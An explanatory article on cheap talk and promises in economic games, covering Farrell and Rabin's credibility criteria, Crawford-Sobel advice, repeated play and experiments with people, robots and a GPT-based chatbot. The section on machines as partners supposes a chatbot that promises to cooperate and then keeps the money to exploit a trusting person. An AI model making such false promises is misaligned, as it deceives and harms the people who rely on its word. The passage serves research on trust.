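# How non-binding messages from AI agents shape human trust and cooperation

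## Costless messages and the games used to study them

Before playing a game for money with a person, an AI agent can write, "I will cooperate if you do." Nothing enforces this message, so the agent can still defect, and the person cannot inspect its program to see which move it will make. Economists call such a message *cheap talk*. They have studied it between people for decades, and more recently between people and machines, to learn when it leads to a better outcome for both sides and when it leaves one of them open to a loss.

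### What makes talk cheap

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) define the term as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". This excludes costly signals, contracts and statements the listener can check. In Michael Spence's standard example of a costly signal, an able worker completes a long education that a less able worker would find too burdensome, so an employer can infer ability from the diploma even if the courses taught nothing useful. A contract is binding: if the agent's owner had signed an agreement to pay the person £50 after any defection, the owner would have a reason to hold the agent to its word, which the agent's message alone does not provide. A seller's remark that a car has four new tyres is verifiable, so a buyer who looks at the tyres does not need to trust the seller.

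Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, treats cheap talk as signalling with a message that is irrelevant to payoffs. If *m* is the message and *a* the pair of moves that follow, each player's payoff satisfies *u*(*m*, *a*) = *u*(*a*), so the same moves give the same payoffs whatever anyone said beforehand. Farrell and Rabin point out that talk can still affect payoffs indirectly, because people respond to it and their responses affect payoffs.

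"Costless" here means that a message costs no money to send. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, note that a speaker who feels guilty about letting down a trusting listener will value the same outcomes differently once the listener expects something. Such a speaker will find it unpleasant to break a promise, even though sending it was free. Experimenters can set the monetary payoffs but not these feelings, and much of the research on promises is an attempt to find out what the feelings are.

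*A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) distinguishes messages about private information, such as a job applicant's claim to be competent, from messages about the speaker's intentions, such as "I will cooperate if you do." Most experiments before the survey studied messages about intentions.

### Three games

Experimenters attach messages to games with few moves and known payoffs so they can see exactly what a listener risks by believing a message. The most familiar of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), a Lancaster University experiment in which people played against a chatbot. They are in points worth 8 pence each, with the player's own payoff listed first.

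| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Defect** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

If the partner cooperates, a player earns 37 by defecting and 30 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 17 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting earns more in both cases, so two players who follow this reasoning get 17 each when they could have had 30. Cooperation here means choosing the action that makes the pair better off, even though another action would earn the chooser more at that moment.

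In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch rabbits alone. Farrell and Rabin give these payoffs:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunt rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Here a hunter who is sure the partner will hunt stag does best by hunting stag too, earning 9 instead of 8. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag earns 9*p* on average and hunting rabbits earns 7 + *p*, so stag is the better choice on average only when *p* is above 7/8. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms notes that the rational choice in this game depends on what a player believes the other will do, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit. Charness (2000) describes the usual situation in games of this kind, in which players must coordinate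 to reach the efficient outcome and can communicate, but no mechanism enforces what they agree.

Both of these games make the players vulnerable to each other at the same time, while the trust game makes one player vulnerable first. In Charness and Dufwenberg's version, player A chooses Out or In. If A chooses Out, the game ends and each player gets $5. If A chooses In, player B can either roll a die or decline to. If B declines, B gets $14 and A gets nothing. If B rolls, B gets $10 whatever the result, and A gets $12 on a roll of 2 to 6 and nothing on a 1, an average of $10.

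The game models employment. A can hire B for a wage of 14. Working costs B 4 and gives the project a five-in-six chance of success, while shirking costs B nothing and guarantees failure. A selfish B would shirk, so an A who expects this doesn't hire B. Each then gets 5, although each would average 10 if A hired B and B worked.

An A who ends up with nothing cannot tell whether B rolled an unlucky number or chose not to roll, because the experimenters never revealed B's choice. If A starts out thinking that B is as likely to roll as not and then receives nothing, A should still put the chance that B rolled at one in seven. B's action is therefore hidden, and a contract could not simply require B to roll, because nobody could prove afterwards that B had failed to.

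Choosing In is an act of trust because A becomes vulnerable to B's choice, expecting it to be favourable. Rolling is trustworthy because B acts favourably towards someone who has trusted B. If A cares only about average earnings, A should choose In when the chance of B rolling is above 50 per cent. In a second version, Charness and Dufwenberg increased the payoff for Out to $7 each, which raises the required chance to 70 per cent.

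*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) uses a trust game without a die. The first player can stop, which gives each player 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. A first player who ends with nothing therefore knows that the second player chose that outcome.

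### One round or many

A one-shot game is played only once with a given partner, so no later round can reward or punish a player's choice. Repeating the game makes this possible, which changes players' incentives considerably. Anwar and Georgalos had each participant play seven supergames, each a whole sequence of rounds with one partner. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another (the continuation probability), which gives an average length of five rounds. The chatbot began each supergame with no memory of the earlier ones, so participants could not carry a reputation from one to the next.

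Two simple plans for a supergame are to always defect and to play grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting in every later round. If the supergame lasts five rounds on average, the player's expected points are as follows.

| | Partner follows grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 5 × 30 = 150 | 0 + 4 × 17 = 68 |
| **Always defect** | 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 | 5 × 17 = 85 |

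Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Cooperating earns more against a partner on grim trigger, and defecting earns more against a constant defector, so a player's best choice depends on which partner they expect. If *p* is the chance that the partner follows grim trigger, then grim trigger is the better plan when 150*p* + 68(1 − *p*) > 105*p* + 85(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 17/62, or about 0.274. Anwar and Georgalos report the same threshold for their game. Real players have many more than two plans, but the calculation explains why messages can do more to encourage cooperation when a game repeats. A message that raises the listener's estimate of *p* from 0.2 to 0.4 gives even a selfish listener a reason to cooperate. No message can do that in a single round of the same game, because defection earns more whatever the listener believes.

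The number of rounds also affects which promises and threats a speaker can carry out. A promise is a commitment to a future action without outside enforcement, and a threat is a statement that the speaker will punish a given action. "I will cooperate if you do" is a conditional promise, and a slightly odd one in a one-shot game with simultaneous moves, because the speaker cannot wait to see whether the other player cooperates. Over several rounds the speaker can wait, and can also threaten to punish the other player in a later round. The coding manual of Anwar and Georgalos gives this example: "if you play B, I'll switch to B next round", where B is the label for defecting.

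The timing of the talk also varies. Pre-play communication happens only before the first choice. Some participants in Lancaster had three minutes with the chatbot at the start of each supergame and then played without further chat, while others had two minutes before every round.

### Messages and measurements

Some experimenters let the players write what they like. Charness and Dufwenberg gave each B a sheet of paper on which to write anything to A, or to decline to write. They chose writing over conversation because faces and voices bring in influences that nobody can control. Free-form messages show which words people pick when they want another person to trust them, but somebody must classify the messages afterwards, which takes some judgement. Charness and Dufwenberg admit that some of their messages could be read as either a promise or empty talk. When Anwar and Georgalos independently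 labelled the strategy stated in a sample of chats, they agreed in 77 to 83 per cent of cases.

Fixed messages avoid this problem. Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, took eight sentences from the messages that Charness and Dufwenberg had collected. Four contained a promise ("Choose In and I will Roll. You have my word.") and four did not ("Good luck!"). Participants who faced different partners heard the same sentences, so wording cannot explain differences in trust between partners. But this kind of experiment cannot show what the speaker would have chosen to say.

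Much of the psychological research on AI asks people how much they trust or like a machine. An answer on a seven-point scale is a kind of cheap talk to the researcher, since it is costless and non-binding, whereas a person who chooses In gives up a certain $5. Crawford explains that experimental economists pay subjects according to the payoffs of the game for this reason. Attitudes can also be a poor guide to conduct. Karpus and colleagues found no clear prediction of behaviour in Japan in earlier work on attitudes. Some studies reported that people there see robots as more humanlike than Westerners do, while a review of 50 studies suggested that they view robots less favourably.

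Choices can also have more than one explanation. Someone may choose In because they like to gamble, so Cominelli and colleagues measured attitudes to risk as well. Charness and Dufwenberg measured beliefs alongside choices by asking each A to guess what proportion of the Bs would roll and paying $5 for a guess within five percentage points. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes a study whose participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in science. Choices for money are still the better evidence, provided that the experimenter has considered what else might explain them.

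### Machines as partners

The machines in these experiments have differed greatly, above all in how their messages relate to their moves. The simplest are scripted programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The designer of such a program writes any messages that accompany it and chooses whether they are true.

Learning algorithms adjust their play to their partner. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues built one called S# (pronounced "S sharp") for repeated games. It has a set of strategies, each with its own ready-made phrases. It selects a strategy whose expected payoff is high enough and which, where possible, fits the partner's last proposal. It follows that strategy for some rounds and then reconsiders. Because the phrases belong to the selected strategy, they describe the plan the program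 is following at the time. In the main study, the computer interface hid whether a participant's partner was a person or the algorithm.

Cominelli and colleagues put a lifelike female humanoid robot in the role of player B. They compared it with a light-emitting box that played the same recordings and with the actress who had recorded them, who wore the robot's wig and clothes. The researchers selected the sentences, but a separate system that simulates moods decided whether the robot or the box would roll.

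Language models, AI systems trained to produce text, can write their own messages and answer whatever a person types. The chatbot in Lancaster ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the instructions told participants that they were dealing with an AI chatbot powered by a language model. It could see the conversation and the history of play when it chose its moves. Like a human player, it was not required by the rules to make moves that matched its messages.

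Exploitation means gaining at another's expense by inviting or using their cooperation and then not returning it. People and machines can each exploit the other. S++, the algorithm from which Crandall and colleagues built S#, learns to take advantage of weaker programs it plays against, and a machine that also talks could use a promise to take advantage of a person. Karpus and colleagues use the term "algorithm exploitation" for people's greater willingness to exploit a cooperative machine than a cooperative human. In the trust game, a chatbot playing B exploits a person if it promises to roll and then keeps the $14. If a person playing B does the same to a chatbot, the person exploits the chatbot, or whoever collects its winnings.

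## When a costless message should be believed

A person who reads "I will roll" must decide whether the words are evidence of anything. Game theorists usually start by assuming that a speaker cares only about their own payoff and will say whatever increases it. Farrell and Rabin assume this too, and also that the listener knows it. Even then, some messages are worth believing in some games.

### Promises that a defector would also make

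Suppose a speaker says "I will cooperate" before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the Lancaster payoffs. A speaker who means it gets 30 if the listener cooperates and nothing if the listener defects. A speaker who plans to defect gets 37 if the listener cooperates and 17 if the listener defects. Both want the listener to cooperate, and since making the promise doesn't change the payoffs, both will make it. A listener who expected 20 per cent of speakers to cooperate should therefore still expect 20 per cent after hearing the promise.

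Believing a promise to cooperate would not help either, since each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Farrell and Rabin conclude that talking cannot get two selfish players to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. They ask why so many textbooks then put the prisoners in separate cells. One of their answers is that real prisoners could threaten to kill each other for confessing, which would change the payoffs.

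The promise to roll in the trust game fails in the same way. If B intends to roll, B gains $5 when A chooses In, because B gets $10 instead of the $5 from Out. If B intends to keep the $14, B gains $9 and so has even more reason to make the promise.

### Self-committing and self-signalling messages

Farrell and Rabin use two properties to judge whether a statement of intention is credible. A message is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker does best by doing what they announced. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma has neither property.

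Their example of a message with both properties involves two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and one poor one. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet at a good restaurant, 1 if they meet at the poor one, and nothing or less if they miss each other. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she wants to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him at Eatery 2, so Roberto can believe her even if he thinks she is completely selfish.

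Such messages can still fail when both people speak. Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If each announces their own favourite, both messages are self-committing and self-signalling, yet they contradict each other. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analysed this problem for firms considering entering a market with room for only one. He showed that talk helps the firms coordinate but cannot fully coordinate them if their interests conflict even a little.

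An *equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each player, such that nobody gains by changing only their own. But every cheap-talk game has a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all messages and the speaker, knowing this, says things unrelated to the truth. Roberto could therefore ignore Susan in equilibrium, though Farrell and Rabin remark that people who reason this way tend to end up eating alone. In their view, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The two properties help listeners answer that question.

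### Aumann's stag hunt

A message can be self-committing without being self-signalling. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point with the stag hunt in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), and Farrell and Rabin retell it with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. The payoffs are in the stag hunt table above.

Artemis says, "I plan to hunt stag." If she thinks Calliope believes her, she expects Calliope to hunt stag, so she does best by hunting stag too, which gets her 9 instead of 8. The message is therefore self-committing. But it is not self-signalling, because Artemis would like Calliope to believe it even if she has decided to hunt rabbits. She would then get 8 if Calliope hunts stag, but 7 if Calliope also hunts rabbits and competes with her. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

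Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument is strong but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on stag. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) explains how both views can hold. Aumann assumes that the speaker chooses a move before choosing a message, and such a speaker announces stag whatever the move. A speaker who has not yet chosen a move may reason that the listener will probably believe an announcement of stag, which makes stag the best move. Charness quotes Farrell's earlier comment that Aumann's criticism is compelling if the player chooses the move first, but that matters are unclear if the message comes first.

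Charness tested this with students in Barcelona, using one-way written messages and payoffs of the same kind. When senders wrote the message before choosing a move, 95 per cent announced the stag. Of those senders, 94 per cent then chose it, as did 94 per cent of the receivers who read that announcement. Without messages, 35 per cent of choices were for the stag. When senders chose first and wrote afterwards, 82 per cent still announced the stag, but only 57 per cent of those announcements were true. In a prisoner's dilemma run as a control, senders kept 7 of 71 promises to cooperate.

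Aumann was right about senders who planned to hunt rabbits. In the message-first games, 19 of the 30 who did so had announced the stag. Charness also ran a version in which the safe move paid the same whatever the partner did, so senders had nothing to gain from misleading anyone. In that version, only 3 of the 23 senders who played safe had announced the risky move. But only 30 of the 330 senders in the message-first games hunted rabbits, too few to make the announcement worthless. A receiver needs to know how common such senders are, which can't be worked out from Aumann's argument.

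Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found more support for Aumann when both players sent messages. Players announced the efficient move 81 per cent of the time but made it only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without messages. In a second game, where players could not gain from misleading their partner, they made the efficient move 77 per cent of the time. Charness repeated the first game with messages from only one player, and the efficient move was made 90 per cent of the time. The lack of self-signalling therefore seems to reduce efficient play less when only one player sends messages. The subjects and the form of the messages also differed between the two experiments, so this explanation is uncertain.

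### Advice from a biased speaker

Speakers also make claims about facts that only they know. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would enjoy a demanding job only when her ability is high, the employer can simply ask her. If she wants the demanding job in any case, perhaps because it pays more, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing from her answer. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the cases in between, where the speaker's interests partly match the listener's.

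In the standard example, an adviser knows a number *t*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A decision maker, who does not know *t*, chooses a number *y*. The decision maker wants *y* to equal *t* and loses (*y* − *t*)². The adviser wants *y* to equal *t* + *b* and loses (*y* − *t* − *b*)². Both people know *b*, the adviser's bias. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who always wants interest rates cut a little further than the central bank does. Both agree that a weaker economy calls for a larger cut, but they disagree about the amount.

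Precise honesty cannot be an equilibrium here. If the decision maker believed every report, the adviser would report *t* + *b* and get their ideal decision. If the decision maker subtracted an amount to correct for this, the adviser would add the same amount to the report. Vague reports can be believed in equilibrium because they don't let the adviser exaggerate by a small amount.

Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with the line between them at *x*. After "low", the decision maker knows that *t* is between 0 and *x* and chooses the middle, *x*/2. After "high", the choice is (1 + *x*)/2. An adviser who sees exactly *t* = *x* must be indifferent between the two words, otherwise advisers just to one side of the line would want to use the wrong one. That adviser's ideal decision, *x* + *b*, must therefore be halfway between the two choices:

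*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = 1/4 + *x*/2

This gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*. With a bias of 0.1, the line is at 0.3, and the decision maker chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An adviser who sees 0.2 would like a decision of 0.3. Saying "high" would lead to 0.65, which is much further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so the adviser truthfully says "low". The messages are informative because the only available lie would move the decision too far.

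As the bias grows, the line moves towards zero and "low" covers fewer cases. At a bias of 0.25 the line reaches zero, so the adviser says "high" whatever the truth is, and babbling is the only equilibrium left.

With more possible messages, the same indifference condition makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. Three intervals at a bias of 0.1 would have lengths *l*, *l* + 0.4 and *l* + 0.8. Because these must add up to 1, *l* would have to be negative, so a bias of 0.1 allows at most two messages. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the general rule that *j* messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/(2*j*(*j* − 1)), which is 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. The table applies the rule to several biases. Its last column shows the decision maker's average loss, the average of (*y* − *t*)².

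| Bias | Most messages | Dividing lines | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.007 |

Even the single distinction at a bias of 0.1 removes more than 60 per cent of the decision maker's loss. Wolitzky shows that the adviser's average loss in this example is the decision maker's plus *b*², so the adviser also gains from clearer communication. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser loses 0.041 on average when using two words, but would lose only 0.01 if able to guarantee complete honesty. Being free to lie therefore leaves a selfish adviser worse off, and promising honesty doesn't solve the problem because the promise would also be cheap talk.

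*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the maximum number of distinct messages a selfish adviser could send in equilibrium as a benchmark for language models. A model that makes substantially more distinctions is revealing more than a selfish adviser could. The calculation assumes that the listener knows the adviser's bias, but a person who takes advice from an unfamiliar seller or chatbot may not.

A speaker with a reason to lie about one question can sometimes be believed on another. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale, so the buyer learns nothing from a claim that both goods are excellent. But the seller doesn't care which good sells, and so has no reason to lie about which is better. In this example, saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer also benefits. Wolitzky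 doubts that the result is robust, because a slight private preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says.

### Repeated play

A selfish player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have a reason to keep a promise to cooperate. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector. In Lancaster these payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0. Let *δ* be the probability that the game continues to another round.

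If both players follow grim trigger, each expects *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + …, which equals *R*/(1 − *δ*). A player who defects at once gets *T* in that round and *P* in every later one, or *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, compares the two. Cooperating is at least as good when

*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

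*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

For the Lancaster payoffs, the minimum continuation probability that can sustain cooperation is 7/20, or 0.35. A defector gains 7 points in the current round and loses 13 in each later round. With a continuation probability of 0.8, four more rounds follow on average, so the defector loses 52 points to gain 7.

Grim trigger and constant defection are therefore both equilibria in Lancaster. Which one the players reach, a question economists call *equilibrium selection*, depends on what they expect of each other. Anwar and Georgalos identify these expectations as what talk can change.

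Andres calculates how confident talk would have to make a player that the partner will cooperate. The threshold of 0.35 applies to a player who is certain that the partner will follow grim trigger. A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to follow grim trigger or always defect needs a continuation probability of at least 24/37, or about 0.65. If a conversation raises the player's confidence in grim trigger to 90 per cent, the threshold falls to about 0.41. In a game with a continuation probability of 0.5, that conversation would lead a selfish player to cooperate instead of defecting. Below 0.35 no conversation could do so, because mutual cooperation under grim trigger is not an equilibrium. Andres cites an experiment by Boczoń and colleagues in which the benefits of talk disappeared when defection was the only equilibrium.

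The payoff for being betrayed, *S*, does not appear in the formula (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), because a player who has no doubts about the partner never expects to receive it. If there is any doubt, *S* matters again. Andres found in his experiments that changing *S* affected cooperation even when players could talk, which suggests that talking reduced their doubts without removing them.

They had reason to keep some doubt. Farrell and Rabin point out that a proposal that both players follow grim trigger is self-committing but not self-signalling, like Artemis's announcement. In Lancaster, a player who intends always to defect expects 105 points if the partner adopts grim trigger and 85 if the partner also always defects, so would gain by proposing it. Farrell and Rabin add that the proposal would become self-signalling if the punishment left a cheat worse off than if nobody had ever cooperated.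 No such punishment is possible in the prisoner's dilemma. In Lancaster, for example, a constant defector always gets at least 17 points a round, which is what mutual defection gives.

### Forgiving a betrayal

Grim trigger depends on a threat that hurts the player who carries it out. After a defection, each player can expect 17 points a round, or 85 over the five rounds that remain on average if the game continues. Returning to cooperation would raise that to 150. If the players can talk at this point, the betrayer can propose that they forget the defection and start again, and a selfish victim would gain by accepting.

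A player who foresees this will not fear the threat. Defecting once and then being forgiven earns 37 points plus an average of four rounds at 30, or 157 in total, compared with 150 for cooperating throughout. So the ability to talk after a betrayal can undermine the agreement that talk made possible at the start. This objection is stronger when players chat before every round than when they can talk only before the first.

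A different punishment can avoid the problem. After a defection, the betrayer must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. If the betrayer refuses, the punishment is postponed to the next round. The victim now gets 37 points during the punishment, so has no reason to cancel it. Accepting the punishment gives the betrayer nothing in that round, but is worth 120 points in total once later cooperation is included. Refusing gives 17 points now and the same punishment later, which is worth 113 in total. Betrayal is no longer worthwhile either, since 37 points followed by the punishment is worth 133, less than the 150 from cooperating.

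Game theorists call an equilibrium *renegotiation-proof* if the players would never agree to abandon its punishments when it was time to carry them out. Anwar and Georgalos note that such cooperative equilibria exist with the payoffs they use. The objection therefore rules out some threats, including grim trigger, but not cooperation. It also suggests that "you will have to make it up to me" is more credible than "I will never cooperate with you again".

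Renegotiation also matters when an adviser and a decision maker deal with each other repeatedly. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies this in the quadratic example of Crawford and Sobel. When the adviser tells the truth, the decision maker responds with a compromise between their two ideal decisions. In any renegotiation-proof arrangement, the decision maker gets the larger share of the gains from honesty.

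### Speakers who dislike lying

These calculations leave out speakers who dislike lying or breaking their word. Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less, and question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests. People may lie less partly because they would feel guilty about disappointing a listener, and partly because they want to keep their word.

Even a modest dislike of breaking promises can change a game. Suppose that breaking a promise feels as bad to a player as losing 10 points. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the Lancaster payoffs, a player who has promised to cooperate now values defecting against a cooperator at 27, less than the 30 from cooperating. Against a defector, defecting is still better than cooperating, at 7 instead of 0. If both players have promised to cooperate and both feel this way, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

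*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older approach to communication in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. A speaker who can lie but dislikes it falls between the two. Even a slight dislike of lying may matter, since Charness notes that in one model of costly messages it leads the players to hunt the stag.

Dislike of lying can also make a promise informative even when many people break theirs. Suppose 100 people play B in the trust game. Forty promise to roll and do so. Thirty keep the $14 but stay silent because they will not lie. The other thirty promise to roll and then keep the money. Without messages, A should put the chance of a roll at 40 per cent and choose Out, since In pays more on average only above 50 per cent. After a promise, the chance is 40 in 70, or 57 per cent, so A should choose In. Promises therefore let A cooperate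 with the forty who keep them, but they also let the thirty liars exploit A, who would otherwise have chosen Out.

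## How talk changes cooperation between people

In a social dilemma, each person does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-person case. Talk between people raises cooperation in social dilemmas much more than it would if people were purely selfish, even when they play the game only once.

In *Behavior, Communication, and Assumptions About Other People's Behavior in a Commons Dilemma Situation*, Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977) put people in groups of eight and had each person make a single anonymous choice to cooperate or defect, worth up to $10.50. Some groups could not talk, and some talked about an unrelated topic. Others discussed the choice, and some of these then held a roll call in which each member declared a non-binding intention. Discussing the choice reduced defection, with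 or without the roll call, but talking about an unrelated topic did not.

Cooperators in these groups expected much less defection from the others than defectors did. People seem to have guessed what others would do partly from what they had decided to do themselves. In a second experiment, Dawes and colleagues also asked observers to predict the choices, and the participants' predictions varied much more than the observers' did. The difference between cooperators' and defectors' expectations is therefore not clear evidence that discussion works by raising people's expectations of each other.

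Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), in *Communication, Commitment, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, compared two explanations for why discussion increases cooperation. Discussion might make people feel part of a group and care about its welfare, or it might lead them to make commitments that they then keep. To separate these explanations, they varied how much one person's cooperation would help the group. Someone who cares about the group's welfare has little reason to cooperate when it hardly helps, but someone who has made a commitment still has a reason. The effect of discussion did not depend on how much cooperation would help, which favours the commitment explanation. This result does not explain why people keep their commitments, which later experimenters studied using promises in trust games.

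### How large the effect is

*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992. In these experiments, face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by more than 45 percentage points on average in one-shot games, and by about 40 in repeated games where people could talk before each round.

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 comparisons of cooperation with and without talk. The average effect size, *d*, was 1.01, meaning that talk raised average cooperation by about one standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. If cooperation followed a bell curve, an average person who could talk would cooperate more than about 84 per cent of the people who could not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups. Whether people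 talked before a repeated game or during it made no statistically significant difference.

The more recent estimate is lower. In *Institutions and cooperation*, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024) gathered six decades of experiments using prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. In the latter, people choose how much to pay into a fund that benefits the whole group. Communication and sanctions raised cooperation more than any other feature they examined. According to the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*, the average effect was 0.46 for allowing communication, based on 191 comparisons in 76 studies, and 0.60 for letting players punish each other. The communication figure matches Balliet's earlier one for written messages, perhaps because more of the later experiments had people type to each other.

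The effects also vary widely around the average. Jin and colleagues calculated a 95 per cent prediction interval of −0.69 to 1.62, the range in which the true effect in a new study of this kind should usually fall. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one in five would be negative, meaning that people cooperated less when they could talk.

Some of the variation depends on who can speak. Across studies, cooperation was higher with two-way discussion than with one-way messages, and one-way messages were not detectably better than silence. In the stag hunt, by contrast, players made the efficient move more often when only one of them sent a message than when both did. In a prisoner's dilemma, a listener can gain by defecting even if they believe the speaker, so it may matter more that the listener has also promised something. But these comparisons are between studies that also differed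 in other ways.

Jin and colleagues found that talk helped more in games where the players' interests conflicted more. They measured how far interests agree by dividing the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game, so a lower number means more conflict. For the Lancaster payoffs this is (30 − 17)/(37 − 0), or 0.35. The finding is surprising if talk works mainly by helping selfish players to coordinate. A tendency to keep commitments would explain it better, since games with more conflict have less cooperation to begin with and so leave more room for talk to increase it.

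### Talking when moves are uncertain

Outside the laboratory, people often cannot tell whether a partner cooperated. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) studied how much this uncertainty matters and when people need to talk in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*. In their example, two workers repeatedly make goods for each other. Each sees the quality of the goods they receive but not the effort behind them, and a careful worker sometimes makes a bad piece.

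In the experiment, 458 participants at the University of Konstanz each played seven supergames, in which every round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. After each round, the computer gave a signal of each player's choice, which was wrong 10 per cent of the time. A player who cooperated got 30 points if the partner's signal was cooperation and nothing if it was defection, while a player who defected got 37 or 17. Even if both players always cooperated, they would see an average of one false signal of defection between them per supergame, given an expected length of five rounds.

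Dvorak and Fehrler varied what the players could see:

| Condition | What a player learned after each round |
|---|---|
| Perfect monitoring | The partner's actual choice and both signals |
| Public monitoring | Both signals, but not the partner's choice |
| Private monitoring | Only the signal of the partner's choice |

Of these, private monitoring makes cooperation hardest. A player who has cooperated does not know whether their partner received a false signal of defection, so if the partner punishes them in the next round, the punishment will look like an unprovoked betrayal.

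They also varied how much pairs could talk. Some pairs could not communicate, some could chat for two minutes before the first round, and some could also chat for another 40 seconds before every later round. Anwar and Georgalos used 108 of these participants as the human comparison group for their chatbot.

Uncertainty about a partner's past actions makes it riskier to start cooperating. Under perfect monitoring, a selfish player choosing between grim trigger and constant defection should choose grim trigger if the partner has more than a 40 per cent chance of doing the same. Under public or private monitoring, the chance must be above 76 or 77 per cent, because a false signal can end cooperation that both players wanted.

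A chat before the first round led to much more cooperation under all three conditions, especially at the start. When players could see each other's choices, the first chat was enough to keep cooperation high, and further chats added little. When they saw only signals, cooperation began high but fell much faster unless they could keep talking. Balliet's finding that the timing of talk makes no clear difference may therefore not apply where people have to guess what their partner did. Players who could talk were also slower to punish an apparent defection and quicker to return to cooperation afterwards.

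The chats suggest that talk worked through agreements, which people mostly reached without explicit promises. Two people coded the chats independently, and Dvorak and Fehrler counted a category only when both had marked it. Before the first round, 42 to 54 per cent of the texts, depending on the monitoring condition, contained a proposal that both players cooperate, and 59 to 69 per cent contained an acceptance of a proposal. Explicit promises appeared in only 4 to 8 per cent, and threats in 3 per cent or fewer. However, someone who replies "ok" to "let's both cooperate" has arguably promised something.

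The later chats let players deal with false signals. Under private monitoring, 64 per cent of players who received their first bad signal after a history of cooperation told their partner about it. The partner then knew that something had gone wrong and could explain that they had cooperated. Almost nobody in the same position who had received a good signal claimed to have received a bad one.

Even selfish players can have reason to report signals truthfully, but only if they neither gain nor lose by punishing their partner. Otherwise they would either report a bad signal after every round to gain from the punishment or hide real ones to avoid the loss. Dvorak and Fehrler therefore constructed an equilibrium that meets this condition. It seems unlikely that many students worked out such a plan in a short chat, so much of the truthfulness in the experiment may have come from ordinary honesty.

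### Messages about intentions

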